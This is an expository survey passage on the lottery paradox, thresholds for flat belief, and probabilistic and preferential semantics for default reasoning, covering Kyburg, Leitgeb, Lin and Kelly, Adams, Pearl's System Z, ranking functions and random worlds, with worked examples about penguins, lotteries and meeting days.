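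In 1991 Poole examined how the lottery paradox arises in default logics, which don't use probabilities. Suppose every kind of bird is unusual in some way. Penguins don't fly, hummingbirds are tiny, sandpipers nest on the ground, and so on. If birds by default fly, are not tiny and nest above ground, a reasoner who applies all the defaults to a bird named Tweety concludes that it is not a penguin, not a hummingbird and not a sandpiper, and eventually rules out every kind of bird. The reasoner has to stop applying some default, stop combining the results, or accept a contradiction.

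Reiter's logic produces one extension for each kind of bird, and in one of them Tweety is a penguin, so a sceptical reasoner cannot conclude that Tweety flies. Doyle's TMS gives an odder result for a lottery with 1,000 tickets. Suppose each node "ticket i loses" has "ticket i wins" on its out-list, and the losses of all the other tickets justify "ticket i wins". The program then has 1,000 legal states, one for each possible winner, and settles into one of them. It holds as a flat belief that a particular ticket wins, a statement with probability 0.001.

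### Kyburg's two levels

Kyburg concluded that beliefs need not be closed under conjunction. *Evidential and Practical Certainty* (Kyburg 1989) describes a reasoner who keeps two sets of statements. The evidential corpus holds data and statistical generalisations that nobody questions in the current context. The practical corpus holds every statement whose probability on that evidence exceeds a level that depends on the context.

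Suppose a method of measuring distance has errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, a single measurement gives 23.40, and three standard deviations count as practical certainty. The statement that the distance lies between 23.25 and 23.55 then goes into the practical corpus, and an engineer can rely on it when designing a bridge. If it later becomes evidentially certain that the distance is 23.00, the statement leaves the corpus. Defaults work in the same way. Evidence that Tweety is a bird makes it practically certain that Tweety flies, and evidence that Tweety is an emu reverses this. When the evidence includes both Nixon's religion and his party, it is not practically certain that he is a pacifist or that he isn't.

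If one statement is in the practical corpus, so is everything it implies. When an argument has several premises, their conjunction must also be probable enough. If a lottery is just large enough for one ticket's loss to meet Kyburg's threshold, he would answer "no" when asked whether a given ticket will win. When asked whether two given tickets will both lose, he would say that he doesn't know and give the probability. *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) calls this second answer "not unreasonable".

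Kyburg's approach makes reasoning in several steps harder. In a TMS, a justification with two nodes on its in-list is valid as soon as both are in. Kyburg's reasoner must go back to the evidence and work out how probable the two are together, which is work that flat beliefs were supposed to avoid. In *Probabilistic Acceptance*, Kyburg argues that life is too short to calculate exact degrees of belief, and that the oddities of probabilistic acceptance are sometimes less awkward than those of other non-monotonic systems. The second point is fair, given that a lottery can produce 1,000 extensions in such a system.

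In *Inference and Acceptance*, a reply to Kyburg, Doyle (1994) objected to using a single threshold throughout a context. He saw accepting a statement as a decision with benefits and drawbacks, so that of two equally probable statements only one may be worth accepting. If acting on a belief gains g when it is true and loses c when it is false, acting on it gains more than it loses on average when the probability exceeds c/(g + c). A loss 99 times the gain gives a threshold of 0.99. Accepting "my ticket loses" might mean throwing the ticket away and risking the loss of the prize, while wrongly accepting an equally probable statement about a train does much less harm. Doyle also doubted that accepting beliefs and periodically revising them always improves on revising probabilities.

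### Exceptions to the threshold

Several philosophers have tried to keep a fixed threshold while excluding lottery statements. Igor Douven's version lets a reasoner accept a probable statement unless it belongs to a self-undermining set. Every statement in such a set has a probability above the threshold, but that probability falls to the threshold or below given all the others. Lottery statements form such a set, so the rule excludes them.

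Unfortunately, every other statement that is less than certain also fails this test. The Encyclopedia explains why with a construction by Kevin Korb. Let A be "the meeting is at two", with probability 0.995. For each of the 1,000 tickets, form the statement "the meeting is not at two, or this ticket loses". Each statement is at least as probable as its ticket losing. If they are all true and the meeting is at two, every ticket loses, which is impossible. The probability of A given these 1,000 statements is therefore 0, and the reasoner may not accept it. In 2006 Douven and Timothy Williamson extended the result to a whole class of formal repairs.

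Silva's *The Lockean Thesis* describes merely statistical evidence as another problem for thresholds. In a standard example, a bus hits a parked car at night. In one version, the blue company runs 90 per cent of the local buses. In the other, two companies run equally many, and an eyewitness who is right 90 per cent of the time says that the bus was blue. The probability that the bus was blue is 0.9 in both versions, but many people think that only the eyewitness justifies a flat belief, and courts do not convict on statistics alone. Lara Buchak concludes that no purely formal condition on degrees of belief can settle what to believe. A TMS can treat the two cases differently because each justification records the evidence it rests on, but only if the problem solver's author has decided that testimony counts and market share doesn't.

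### Probabilities that stay high

Hannes Leitgeb keeps beliefs consistent and closed under logic, and lets the threshold vary. On his view, a reasoner believes A exactly when

P(A | B) > r for every B that the reasoner does not disbelieve,

where r is at least one half. A belief must remain probable whatever the reasoner learns, provided that it did not already reject what it learns.

When r is one half, there is a simple test. Take the reasoner's strongest belief, the one that implies all the others, and list the cases it leaves open. Each of these must be more probable than all the excluded cases combined. If one were not, the reasoner could learn that the truth is either that case or an excluded one, and its belief would then no longer be more likely than not. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* that the beliefs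 above a threshold are closed under logic exactly when this condition holds. The condition also implies that a strongest belief that leaves n cases open must have a probability above n/(n + 1), which is about 0.91 for ten cases.

In the lottery, every ticket is equally likely to win, so a reasoner who distinguishes all 1,000 outcomes cannot believe of any particular ticket that it will lose. By Flaminio and colleagues' result, the threshold for belief must be above 0.999, which only certainties meet. But if the reasoner considers just two cases, "ticket 1 wins" and "some other ticket wins", it can believe that ticket 1 will lose, so its beliefs depend on how finely it divides the possibilities.

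Kelly and Lin have a more worrying example. A doctor thinks that a patient named Job will survive exactly n months with probability 1/2ⁿ. The probability that he will die within a year is above 0.999, yet the theory does not let her believe this. For every n, the probability of dying in month n exactly equals the total for all later months, but the test requires it to be greater, so no limit on Job's survival passes. If she moves a little probability from the third month to the first, she may believe that he will be dead within two months. Hans Rott, in *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States*, argues that the theory may be too sceptical for real life, which seems right in Job's case.

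### Keeping pace with conditioning

Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly imagine a reasoner with a slow, accurate system of probabilities and a quick system of flat beliefs. During the day she revises her flat beliefs as news arrives, and overnight the slow system conditions on the same news. She wakes with the beliefs she went to sleep with if accepting beliefs and then revising them gives the same result as conditioning the probabilities and then accepting beliefs. When an acceptance rule and a revision method fit together in this way, Lin and Kelly say that the revision method tracks conditioning.

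The best-known theory of flat revision is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Two of its principles cover evidence that is consistent with the old beliefs. Preservation forbids dropping any of those beliefs, and Inclusion forbids adding anything that does not follow from them together with the evidence.

Suppose a meeting is on Wednesday with probability 0.45, Thursday with 0.25, Friday with 0.20 and Monday with 0.10. The table gives the strongest belief that each of three acceptance rules yields after conditioning. The stability rule is a stricter version of Leitgeb's theory that requires the reasoner to adopt the strongest belief that passes the test. Lin and Kelly's odds rule rejects any case that is less than a fixed fraction as probable as another case, here one half.

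| Acceptance rule | At first | On learning "not Wednesday" | On learning "not Friday" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of at least 0.9 | Wed, Thu or Fri | Thu, Fri or Mon | Wed, Thu or Mon |
| Stability rule | Wed, Thu or Fri | Thu or Fri | Wed |
| Odds rule | Wed or Thu | Thu or Fri | Wed or Thu |

The belief changes in every row violate AGM. The threshold believer had ruled out Monday but considers it possible again after either piece of news, which violates Preservation. Under the stability rule, the news about Friday leads to a flat belief in Wednesday, although the old beliefs and the news together imply only Wednesday or Thursday. This violates Inclusion. A reasoner using the odds rule believes Wednesday or Thursday, learns that it is not Wednesday, and fails to conclude Thursday, which violates Preservation.

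Lin and Kelly proved that some such failure is unavoidable. Suppose that a question has at least three possible answers. No acceptance rule allows AGM revision to track conditioning in every case if it meets four conditions:

- It never accepts a contradiction.
- For each answer, there is some range of probabilities, and not just certainty, over which it accepts that answer.
- There is also some range over which it leaves two or more answers open.
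- Once it accepts an answer, it goes on accepting it as that answer's probability rises and the others shrink in proportion.

The theorem does not show that flat beliefs and degrees of belief are incompatible. Gärdenfors showed that believing only what has probability 1 satisfies AGM, but this rule breaks the second condition. Ted Shear and Branden Fitelson found that ordinary thresholds up to about 0.618 also satisfy AGM, provided that the beliefs before and after learning are consistent and closed under logical consequence. A threshold does not guarantee either property.

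Lin and Kelly give up AGM. Conditioning removes some cases and scales up the rest by the same factor, so the odds between the remaining cases stay the same. A reasoner who remembers which cases were more than twice as probable as which others can therefore revise its flat beliefs without the probabilities, and will always agree with someone who conditions. The apparent lapse over Thursday also makes sense, because Friday was rejected only because Wednesday was more than twice as probable. When Wednesday is ruled out, the reason for rejecting Friday is lost, much as a node in a TMS goes out when it loses its only justification. Preservation forbids this kind of undercutting.

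The odds rule also handles Job's case. With a limit of 1,023 to 1, the doctor believes that Job will survive at most ten months. The rule still yields no belief about any ticket in the lottery. *A geo-logical solution to the lottery paradox, with applications to conditional logic* (Lin and Kelly, 2012) says that its rules avoid ad hoc restrictions and validate exactly Ernest Adams's logic of conditionals, which has the same rules as System P.

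Leitgeb prefers to require only that the reasoner's strongest belief pass the stability test, not that it be the strongest proposition that passes. The reasoner may then keep believing "Wednesday or Thursday" after the news about Friday, as AGM demands, but the implied threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.875. Mierzewski (2025), in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*, finds it unclear why such a shift would be rational for anyone not already committed to AGM. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) identifies a related gap. Stability guarantees that a believed statement will still be probable after the reasoner learns something compatible with it, but not that the reasoner will still believe it. That requires a separate principle of persistence, without which a reasoner could learn something it already believed and drop all its other beliefs in response.

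Mierzewski instead keeps the stability rule and works out exactly which methods of revision it produces. They satisfy Preservation but do not always allow reasoning by cases. In the example, a reasoner told "Wednesday or Thursday" believes Wednesday, and so does one told "Wednesday or Friday", but one told "Wednesday, Thursday or Friday" does not, because Wednesday's 0.45 is no more than the 0.25 plus 0.20 for the other two days. No ranking of the days by plausibility can reproduce this pattern. Mierzewski's description uses no numbers, but he grants that its conditions are intricate enough to encode some of the probabilities implicitly.

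## Defaults as conditional probabilities close to one

With a fixed threshold for belief, someone can believe two conclusions but not their conjunction, because the uncertainties add up. In *The Logic of Conditionals* (1975), the philosopher Ernest Adams avoided this problem by not fixing the threshold. Judea Pearl developed Adams's idea into a theory of defaults in *Logic and Probability*, a chapter of a 1988 book. Pearl's theory is the main attempt to unite default reasoning with probability, and it explains what a default means in terms of probabilities without requiring anyone to supply a number.

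### Adams's criterion

Write a ⇒ b for "if a, then normally b", and read it as the claim that P(b | a) is close to 1. For Adams, a default follows from some given defaults if we can force its conditional probability as near to 1 as we wish by taking those of the given defaults near enough to 1. Lehmann and Magidor, in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?*, state this exactly. A set K of defaults entails a ⇒ b if

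for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, whenever P(d | c) ≥ 1 − δ for every default c ⇒ d in K, also P(b | a) ≥ 1 − ε.

The condition covers every probability distribution that gives a, and the "if" part of each default in K, a probability above 0.

To be 0.99 sure that the professor is at work and her light is on, it is enough to be 0.995 sure of each. In general, for any ε > 0, the conjunction has probability at least 1 − ε if each conjunct has probability at least 1 − ε/2, so the two defaults entail their conjunction. The lottery paradox does not arise, because the probabilities of "this ticket loses" for all 1,000 tickets and of "some ticket wins" cannot all be arbitrarily close to 1 together. Adams counts such a set of defaults as inconsistent.

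Pearl's chapter uses the criterion to distinguish exceptions, ambiguity and inconsistency. Penguins are an exception to "birds fly", since the probabilities of "birds fly" and "penguins do not fly" can both be as close to 1 as we like. Nixon is an ambiguous case, because the defaults about Quakers and Republicans put no limit on the proportion of pacifists among people who are both. "Birds fly" and "birds do not fly" are inconsistent, because their probabilities add up to 1 and cannot both be high. Reiter's logic gives two extensions both for Nixon and for a bird under the inconsistent pair, so it does not distinguish ambiguity from inconsistency.

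### The rules of System P

Adams found a short list of rules that, given a finite and consistent set of defaults, yields exactly the defaults his criterion allows. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor reached the same rules using a different approach in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* (1990) and named them System P.

| Rule | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | a ⇒ a | What we know is among our conclusions |
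| Left logical equivalence | If a and b are logically equivalent, a ⇒ c gives b ⇒ c | The wording of the evidence makes no difference |
| Right weakening | If b logically implies c, a ⇒ b gives a ⇒ c | We may conclude whatever our conclusions imply |
| And | a ⇒ b and a ⇒ c give a ⇒ (b ∧ c) | We may combine conclusions |
| Or | a ⇒ c and b ⇒ c give (a ∨ b) ⇒ c | We may reason by cases |
| Cautious monotony | a ⇒ b and a ⇒ c give (a ∧ b) ⇒ c | Learning something we expected removes no conclusion |

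Kraus and colleagues defend the Or rule with an example. If a party is normally great when John comes, and normally great when Cathy comes, we should want to go if we hear that at least one of them will be there. Sceptical reasoning in Reiter's logic breaks the rule of cautious monotony.

System P does not include chaining, the rule that a ⇒ b and b ⇒ c give a ⇒ c. Chaining would restore monotonicity. For example, logic alone gives (penguin ∧ bird) ⇒ bird, and chaining this with bird ⇒ flies would give (penguin ∧ bird) ⇒ flies. Without chaining, System P blocks the bad inference about the lawn, from "sprinkler ⇒ wet grass" and "wet grass ⇒ rain" to "sprinkler ⇒ rain". It does allow a weaker rule, Cut, in which a ⇒ b and (a ∧ b) ⇒ c give a ⇒ c. For the lawn, Cut would need the default (sprinkler ∧ wet grass) ⇒ rain, which is implausible.

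### Penguins

The three defaults are penguin ⇒ bird, penguin ⇒ not flies, and bird ⇒ flies. Cautious monotony applied to the two about penguins gives

(penguin ∧ bird) ⇒ not flies.

So we conclude that a creature known to be both a penguin and a bird does not fly. The opposite conclusion would require full monotonicity, which would let us infer "birds that are penguins fly" from "birds fly". The more specific default therefore takes precedence without anyone having to rank the defaults or name the exception.

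Birds that are penguins normally do not fly, and all other birds are non-penguins, so by the Or rule, birds are normally either non-penguins or flightless. Birds also normally fly, so by the And rule, they are normally not penguins.

The probabilities show why. Suppose that each of the three defaults holds to within d, meaning that its conditional probability is at least 1 − d. Then at least 1 − 2d of penguins are flightless birds. But flightless birds make up at most d of all birds, so

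P(penguin) × (1 − 2d) ≤ d × P(bird), and hence P(penguin) / P(bird) ≤ d / (1 − 2d).

When d = 0.05, penguins can make up at most 0.056 of birds. On the island they make up 0.02, well within the limit. The limit shrinks to 0 as d does, so if nearly all birds fly and nearly all penguins are flightless birds, penguins must be rare among birds.

### Normal states

Kraus and colleagues adapted an idea from Yoav Shoham rather than starting from probability. Shoham had proposed chronological minimality as a solution to the Yale shooting problem. A preferential model has a set of states, each describing one way things might be, and an ordering in which some states are more normal than others. The default a ⇒ b holds in the model if b is true in every state that is most normal among those where a is true.

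Suppose a model has three states, ranked by how normal they are. Tweety is a flying bird and not a penguin in the most normal state, a penguin that does not fly in the next, and a penguin that flies in the least normal. A reasoner told only that Tweety is a bird concludes that Tweety flies, because Tweety flies in the most normal state. A reasoner told that Tweety is a penguin must rule out that state, and concludes from the most normal remaining one that Tweety does not fly. New information can therefore change a conclusion by ruling out the states it was based on.

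The ordering has to be transitive, and no state may be more normal than itself. It must also be smooth, meaning that every state where a holds is either one of the most normal such states or less normal than one of them. Smoothness matters only when there are infinitely many states. The ordering may leave two states unranked relative to each other. For example, a state where Nixon is a pacifist and a state where he is not can both be among the most normal, and then the model supports neither conclusion.

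Kraus and colleagues proved that a set of defaults obeys all the rules of System P exactly when some preferential model produces it. They also used these models to criticise older systems. "Penguins normally fly" is false, but "normally, a thing either is not a penguin or flies" is acceptable because most things are not penguins. Circumscription translates both into the formula that every penguin that is not abnormal flies, so the user has to set priorities among kinds of abnormality to distinguish them. Preferential models distinguish them because the first claim is about the most normal penguins and the second is about the most normal things.

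### Why the two accounts agree

A theory of normal states and a theory of probabilities near 1 thus lead to the same rules, an agreement Pearl called remarkable. Lehmann and Magidor derive probabilities from the states by sorting them into levels, from the most normal down, and giving each level a total probability ε times that of the level above. With ε = 0.01, flying birds in the example have nearly all the probability, grounded penguins about 0.01 and flying penguins about 0.0001. Birds then fly with a probability of 0.99, and penguins fail to fly with the same probability. As ε shrinks, the probability of every default that holds in the model approaches 1. The probability of a default that does not hold stays at or below 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of states in the highest level at which its "if" part is true.

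The explanation in Friedman and Halpern, in *Plausibility Measures and Default Reasoning*, goes deeper. They replace probabilities with plausibilities, which can be compared but need not be numbers. The only requirement at the start is that a set is at least as plausible as any set it contains. A default a ⇒ b holds if "a and b" is more plausible than "a and not b", or if a is impossible. If plausibility is ordinary probability, this is just the threshold of one half, and the And rule can fail. The rules of System P are all valid if and only if two further conditions hold:

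- For any three sets A, B and C that do not overlap, if A ∪ B is more plausible than C, and A ∪ C is more plausible than B, then A is more plausible than B ∪ C.
- If two sets are both impossible, so is their union.

The first condition implies that if A beats B and A beats C, then A beats B ∪ C, so small doubts never add up to a large one. Ordinary probability violates the first condition. If A has probability 0.2, and B and C have 0.4 each, then A ∪ B beats C and A ∪ C beats B, but B ∪ C beats A by 0.8 to 0.2.

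For the rules to be complete as well as valid, the theory must permit, for any list of mutually exclusive statements, some ordering that ranks them strictly from first to last, with the last impossible. This is a weak demand, and every serious proposal meets it. Friedman and Halpern conclude that it is "almost inevitable" for different theories of defaults to arrive at System P. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that the theories share the assumption that doubts do not accumulate, which a probabilist may well reject.

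Preferential models and Adams's approach also disagree once statements about all individuals are allowed. Friedman, Halpern and Koller, in *First-Order Conditional Logic Revisited*, consider an infinite lottery in which each ticket normally loses and some ticket normally wins. In preferential models, every ticket loses in the most normal states, which contradicts the default that some ticket wins. Adams's approach can satisfy both defaults, because each ticket's chance of winning can shrink towards 0 while the probability that some ticket wins stays at 1.

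### Red birds

System P cannot derive "red birds normally fly" from "birds normally fly". Adams's criterion requires a conclusion to be highly probable in every distribution that fits the defaults, and in some of these red birds are very rare and none of them flies. The default allows such exceptions, as it does with penguins. The same problem arises for birds seen on a Tuesday. Reiter's default rule supports the conclusion that a red bird flies, because it applies to any bird unless the conclusion contradicts what is known.

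A further principle, rational monotony, would fill the gap:

if a ⇒ c holds and a ⇒ not-b does not, then (a ∧ b) ⇒ c holds.

Under this principle, only information that the reasoner expected to be false can remove a conclusion. For example, a reasoner who concludes that birds fly, and does not expect birds not to be red, also concludes that red birds fly. The principle holds in preferential models whose states are ranked in levels, as in Lehmann and Magidor's construction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Defeasible Reasoning*, it also has a counterpart in David Lewis's logic of counterfactuals ("if it were the case that …"), and removing this principle and one other from Lewis's logic gives Adams's logic.

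Considering only models with levels is not enough to conclude that red birds fly. Lehmann and Magidor proved that the defaults holding in *all* such models are exactly those that System P already gives, as Friedman and Halpern's result would lead us to expect. Red birds are abnormal in some of these models, and one counterexample is enough to block the conclusion. To go beyond System P, a theory has to select one particular model.

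### System Z and rational closure

Lehmann and Magidor select the model in which everything is as normal as the defaults allow, and call the resulting set of conclusions the rational closure. Pearl's version of the construction, published in 1990, is System Z. It sorts the defaults into ranks:

1. A default gets rank 0 if some possible case fits its "if" part and its conclusion without breaking any default in the set. A flying bird that is not a penguin breaks nothing, so "birds fly" has rank 0.
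2. The other two defaults fail this test. A penguin that is a flightless bird breaks "birds fly", and a penguin of any other kind breaks a default about penguins.
3. Set aside the defaults of rank 0 and repeat the test on the rest. The flightless penguin now breaks nothing, so "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly" both have rank 1.

Each possible case then gets its own rank, which is 0 if the case breaks no default and otherwise one more than the highest rank among the defaults it breaks.

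| Case | Defaults broken | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Flying bird, not a penguin | none | 0 |
| Flightless bird, not a penguin | birds fly | 1 |
| Flightless penguin, a bird | birds fly | 1 |
| Flying penguin, a bird | penguins do not fly | 2 |
| Penguin that is not a bird | penguins are birds, at least | 2 |

A default a ⇒ b follows if the lowest rank of a case with a and b is below the lowest rank of a case with a and not b. Penguins do not fly, because the lowest rank is 1 for a penguin that does not fly and 2 for one that does. Colour appears in no default and therefore changes no rank, so red birds fly and black penguins do not. System Z does not determine whether a flightless bird is a penguin, because the lowest rank is 1 either way. On the island, the probability that a flightless bird was a penguin was 0.4.

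With n defaults, the computation takes on the order of n² checks of whether a set of ordinary logical formulas can all be true. These checks are fast when the defaults have a simple enough form.

Assuming that everything is as normal as possible can lead to wrong conclusions. Suppose the only defaults are "sprinkler ⇒ wet grass" and "wet grass ⇒ rain", which both get rank 0. When the sprinkler is on, a night with wet grass and rain violates neither default, while any night without rain violates one, so it follows in System Z that it rained. System P does not allow this chaining. In this case, adding another true default, that the sprinkler is normally off, fixes the problem. Every night with the sprinkler on is then abnormal and has at least rank 1. A night with the sprinkler on, wet grass and no rain also has rank 1, so rain no longer follows.

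### Penguins without wings

In System Z, a penguin's inability to fly also blocks every other default about birds, including those that should still apply to it. Suppose we add the default that birds have wings, which gets rank 0. A flightless penguin already has rank 1 because it breaks "birds fly". A flightless penguin without wings also breaks the new default, but its rank is still 1, because only the highest rank among the broken defaults counts. The two cases tie, so System Z does not conclude that penguins have wings.

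Lehmann and Magidor discuss a similar case. Most Swedes are blond and tall, and Jon is a short Swede. The rational closure gives no expectation about Jon's hair, and they defend this. If short Swedes turn out to be mostly blond, we can add that as a default. But if the system had concluded that Jon was blond when only half of short Swedes are, we could not remove the conclusion by adding "short Swedes are not blond", because that is false too.

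This is a fair point about a language that contains only positive defaults, but it applies equally to red birds, and the rational closure does infer that they fly. It also means that whoever writes the defaults must list, for each exceptional class, everything that class has in common with the rest. Reiter's logic has the opposite strengths. Each default applies separately, so the logic can infer that penguins have wings without an extra rule, but someone must specify that the penguin rule overrides the bird rule.

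In 1990 Moisés Goldszmidt, Paul Morris and Pearl proposed another way to select a single model. Among the distributions that satisfy the defaults, they chose the one with the greatest entropy, the measure of spread that the General Diagnostic Engine uses to choose its next measurement. Roughly, each broken default then adds its own penalty, so a wingless penguin, which breaks two defaults, is less normal than a winged one, which breaks one. This restores the conclusion that penguins have wings. However, the computation is more complicated, and the results depend more on how the author phrases the defaults. The paper *On Rational Entailment for Propositional Typicality Logic* (2018) describes rational closure as the basic form of inference from such defaults and the basis for bolder forms, but not the only acceptable one.

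### Ranking functions

The ranks of cases in System Z are an example of a ranking function, which the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn introduced in 1988. A ranking function κ gives each possible case a whole number, 0, 1, 2 and so on, or infinity, as its degree of surprise. The rank of a statement is the lowest rank among the cases where it is true, and at least one case must have rank 0. The rank of b given a is

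κ(b | a) = κ(a ∧ b) − κ(a).

If rank n stands for a probability of about εⁿ, with ε tiny, this is conditional probability with subtraction in place of division. Taking the lowest rank replaces adding probabilities, because a sum of very unequal numbers is close to the largest of them. In the table, penguins have rank 1 and flying penguins have rank 2, so given that Tweety is a penguin, flying has rank 2 − 1 = 1 and not flying has rank 0.

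A reasoner believes a statement outright when its negation has a rank above 0, and the higher that rank, the firmer the belief. Ranks therefore also order beliefs by entrenchment. Doyle's program had no such ordering to use when it had to choose which assumption to give up.

Ranking functions also permit a change of mind that strict conditioning forbids. Spohn's rule is a counterpart of Jeffrey's. The reasoner learns e with some firmness n, by shifting the ranks so that the best case with e has rank 0 and the best case without e has rank n. Suppose Tweety is a bird and the reasoner learns, with firmness 3, that it is a penguin:

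| | At first | "A penguin", firmness 3 | "Not a penguin after all", firmness 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying, not a penguin | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Flightless, not a penguin | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Flightless penguin | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Flying penguin | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The reasoner gives up the belief that Tweety flies and later regains it, as a truth maintenance system would. It uses four numbers and stores no reasons, but it has to decide how firmly to accept each new piece of information.

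### Objections from real frequencies

Critics objected to the probabilistic reading almost as soon as it appeared. In *Probabilistic Semantics and Defaults*, Neufeld and Poole (1988) argued that, in general, nobody can find conditional probabilities infinitely close to 1 in a real domain. On the island, 5 per cent of birds do not fly, so the probability that a bird there flies is 0.95, which is not infinitely close to 1.

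Neufeld and Poole also objected that this reading of defaults makes exceptional subclasses improbable. An emu is a bird that does not fly, so by the argument about penguins the probability of an emu must be close to 0. Kangaroos are exceptional for having marsupial births and platypuses for laying eggs, so they must be improbable too. Neufeld and Poole conclude that if every Australian animal is an emu, a kangaroo, a platypus or a dingo, and dingos are not exceptional in any way, then an Australian animal is almost certainly a dingo.

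That last step needs an extra assumption. The three exceptional kinds may be rare among all animals and still common among Australian ones, if Australian animals are rare. System P leaves this possibility open, so it does not conclude that the animal is a dingo. System Z does, because it treats Australian animals as normal unless the defaults prevent it. The complaint is therefore strongest against the systems that go beyond System P. Even so, it is odd to infer from a few statements about birds that emus are rare, and the conclusion can be false. Neufeld and Poole mention an example in which most birds in springtime are flightless nestlings. People still say that birds fly, although the conditional probability that a bird flies is then below one half.

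An alternative proposal reads "birds fly" as P(flies | bird) > P(flies), meaning that learning something is a bird raises the probability that it flies. This holds even in spring, when many birds are nestlings that cannot yet fly. The reading also fits "Irish Canadians have red hair", which few people mean as a claim about the majority. It does not support the default "birds are not emus", because learning that something is a bird raises the probability that it is an emu. But its conclusions give only the direction in which a probability changes, so they never justify concluding outright that Tweety flies.

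### Finite bounds

Adams's criterion guarantees that conclusions are highly probable if the defaults are probable enough, without requiring probabilities infinitely close to 1. In *Propagating probabilities in System P*, Bourne and Parsons show, for each rule of System P, how probable the conclusion is when the defaults are only moderately probable. A default's error is the most that its conditional probability can fall short of 1.

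| Rule | Errors of the premises | Error of the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Right weakening | e₁ | e₁ |
| And, Or, Cut | e₁ and e₂ | e₁ + e₂ |
| Cautious monotony, adding b to the premises and keeping c | e₁ for b, e₂ for c | e₂ / (1 − e₁) |

In their example, a party that Linda attends is great, with an error of 0.01. Linda brings her new boyfriend Steve, a mime artist, with an error of 0.1. When both are there, the party is quiet because everyone is watching Steve, with an error of 0.05. By cautious monotony, a party with Linda and Steve is great with an error of 0.01/0.9, or about 0.011. The And rule adds the 0.05 error to give 0.061, so such a party is great and quiet with a probability of about 0.94 or more.

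The vanishing subclass also appears here, with finite errors. Another of their defaults is that great parties are noisy, with an error of 0.1. The parties Linda attends are exceptions, and the rules show that she stays away from any given party with a probability of at least 0.74. This looks much less absurd than a probability of nearly 1, and it is a legitimate inference if the figures are right. The bound is also loose. Great, quiet parties are at most 0.1 of all parties and at least 0.84 of those Linda attends, so she attends at most 0.1/0.84, or 0.12, of all parties and stays away from at least 0.88. A step-by-step proof gives a valid bound, but it can lose information that a direct calculation would use.

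The errors never shrink along a proof, so Bourne and Parsons accept that the inputs must be very reliable or the proofs short.

### Big-stepped probabilities

Another reply is that the rules of System P hold exactly, without infinitesimals, for some ordinary distributions. Salem Benferhat, Didier Dubois and Henri Prade studied "big-stepped" distributions, in which each case is more probable than all the less probable cases put together. With one of these, a reasoner can believe whatever has a probability above one half and still combine conclusions freely. The big-stepped condition is the test from Leitgeb's stability theory, applied at every level instead of one.

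The island is an example because each count is larger than the sum of the smaller ones. It has 950 flying birds, 30 flightless birds other than penguins, and 20 penguins. The lawn is another example, with 665 nights of neither rain nor sprinkler, 285 of rain only, 35 of sprinkler only and 15 of both. Wet grass there normally means rain, but a night with the sprinkler on normally has no rain, and both conclusions are right more often than not.

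However, an irrelevant distinction can destroy this property. If half the birds of each kind are red, the flying birds split into two cases of 475, and neither outweighs the other cases combined. The reasoner then accepts "it flies" (0.95) and "it is red or flightless" (0.525) but not "it is red" (0.5), although that follows from the other two. This is the same problem that thresholds had before. The reply therefore explains why default reasoning works when a few cases dominate, each outweighing all the less probable ones combined, but it gives no reason to expect this pattern in general.

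### Counting possible worlds

The random-worlds method derives degrees of belief from statistics. Friedman, Halpern and Koller stress that "most birds fly" is about the proportion of birds that fly, while "Tweety probably flies" is about one bird. Adams's criterion doesn't connect the two. *Statistical Foundations for Default Reasoning*, by Bacchus, Grove and colleagues, connects them through a principle of indifference. A world is a complete specification of which individuals have which properties, and the reasoner gives equal probability to every world that fits what it knows. The degree of belief in a statement is the limit of the proportion of these worlds in which it is true, as the number of individuals grows.

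The knowledge base can include exact proportions, such as "90 per cent of birds fly", as well as defaults, which become "almost all birds fly". The true proportion then determines how good an approximation the default is, so the theory can help decide when to adopt a default.

A small example shows how this approach handles red birds. Suppose there are 100 birds, exactly 90 of which fly, and nothing is known about their colours. Tweety flies in 90 per cent of the ways to choose which 90 birds fly. Every choice allows the same number of colourings in which Tweety is red, so Tweety also flies in 90 per cent of the worlds where it is red. So learning that Tweety is red does not change the probability that it flies. This follows from the fact that worlds in which colour and flight are unrelated vastly outnumber the rest, without any assumption that colour is irrelevant.

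The method also gives priority to more specific statistics, so it concludes that penguins do not fly. Bacchus and colleagues note that most theories of defaults fail either to do this or to ignore irrelevant facts, and that theirs does both from a single principle. For simple defaults like those in this section, the method gives the same conclusions as the maximum-entropy approach of Goldszmidt, Morris and Pearl, including that penguins have wings. Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues add in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* that an assumption of independence between unconnected properties also follows from the counting. That would settle Nixon's case, which depended on whether being a Quaker and being a Republican were independent, but only by assuming an independence that the reasoner does not know to hold.

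The answers depend on the vocabulary. If the language has only the word "red", an individual about which nothing is known is red in half the worlds. If it has exactly three colour words, including "red", and everything has exactly one of those colours, the individual is red in one third of the worlds. Bacchus and colleagues accept that seemingly equivalent descriptions can lead to different conclusions, but argue that the choice of words often reflects real expectations. This is sometimes true, but whoever writes the database may not know which expectations their choice of words reflects.

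Causation is also a problem, because counting worlds treats "the gun is loaded" and "the victim survives" as properties like any others. The knowledge base therefore has to state the causal direction explicitly, which Bacchus and colleagues think is where it belongs. The degrees of belief are also impossible to compute in general once the language includes a relation between two individuals, such as "is a parent of". Finally, as Bacchus and colleagues acknowledge, not all defaults have a basis in statistics, so the method is of little use for policies such as the department's Wednesday meetings.

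## What each method has to store

A truth maintenance system stores a justification for each inference, and a probabilistic reasoner stores a joint distribution or the conditional probability tables of a Bayesian network. The AGM theory of belief revision represents a reasoner by a set of beliefs and an entrenchment ordering that determines which beliefs to give up first. It stores no probabilities and no record of how the reasoner arrived at those beliefs.

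### Three ways to change a set of beliefs

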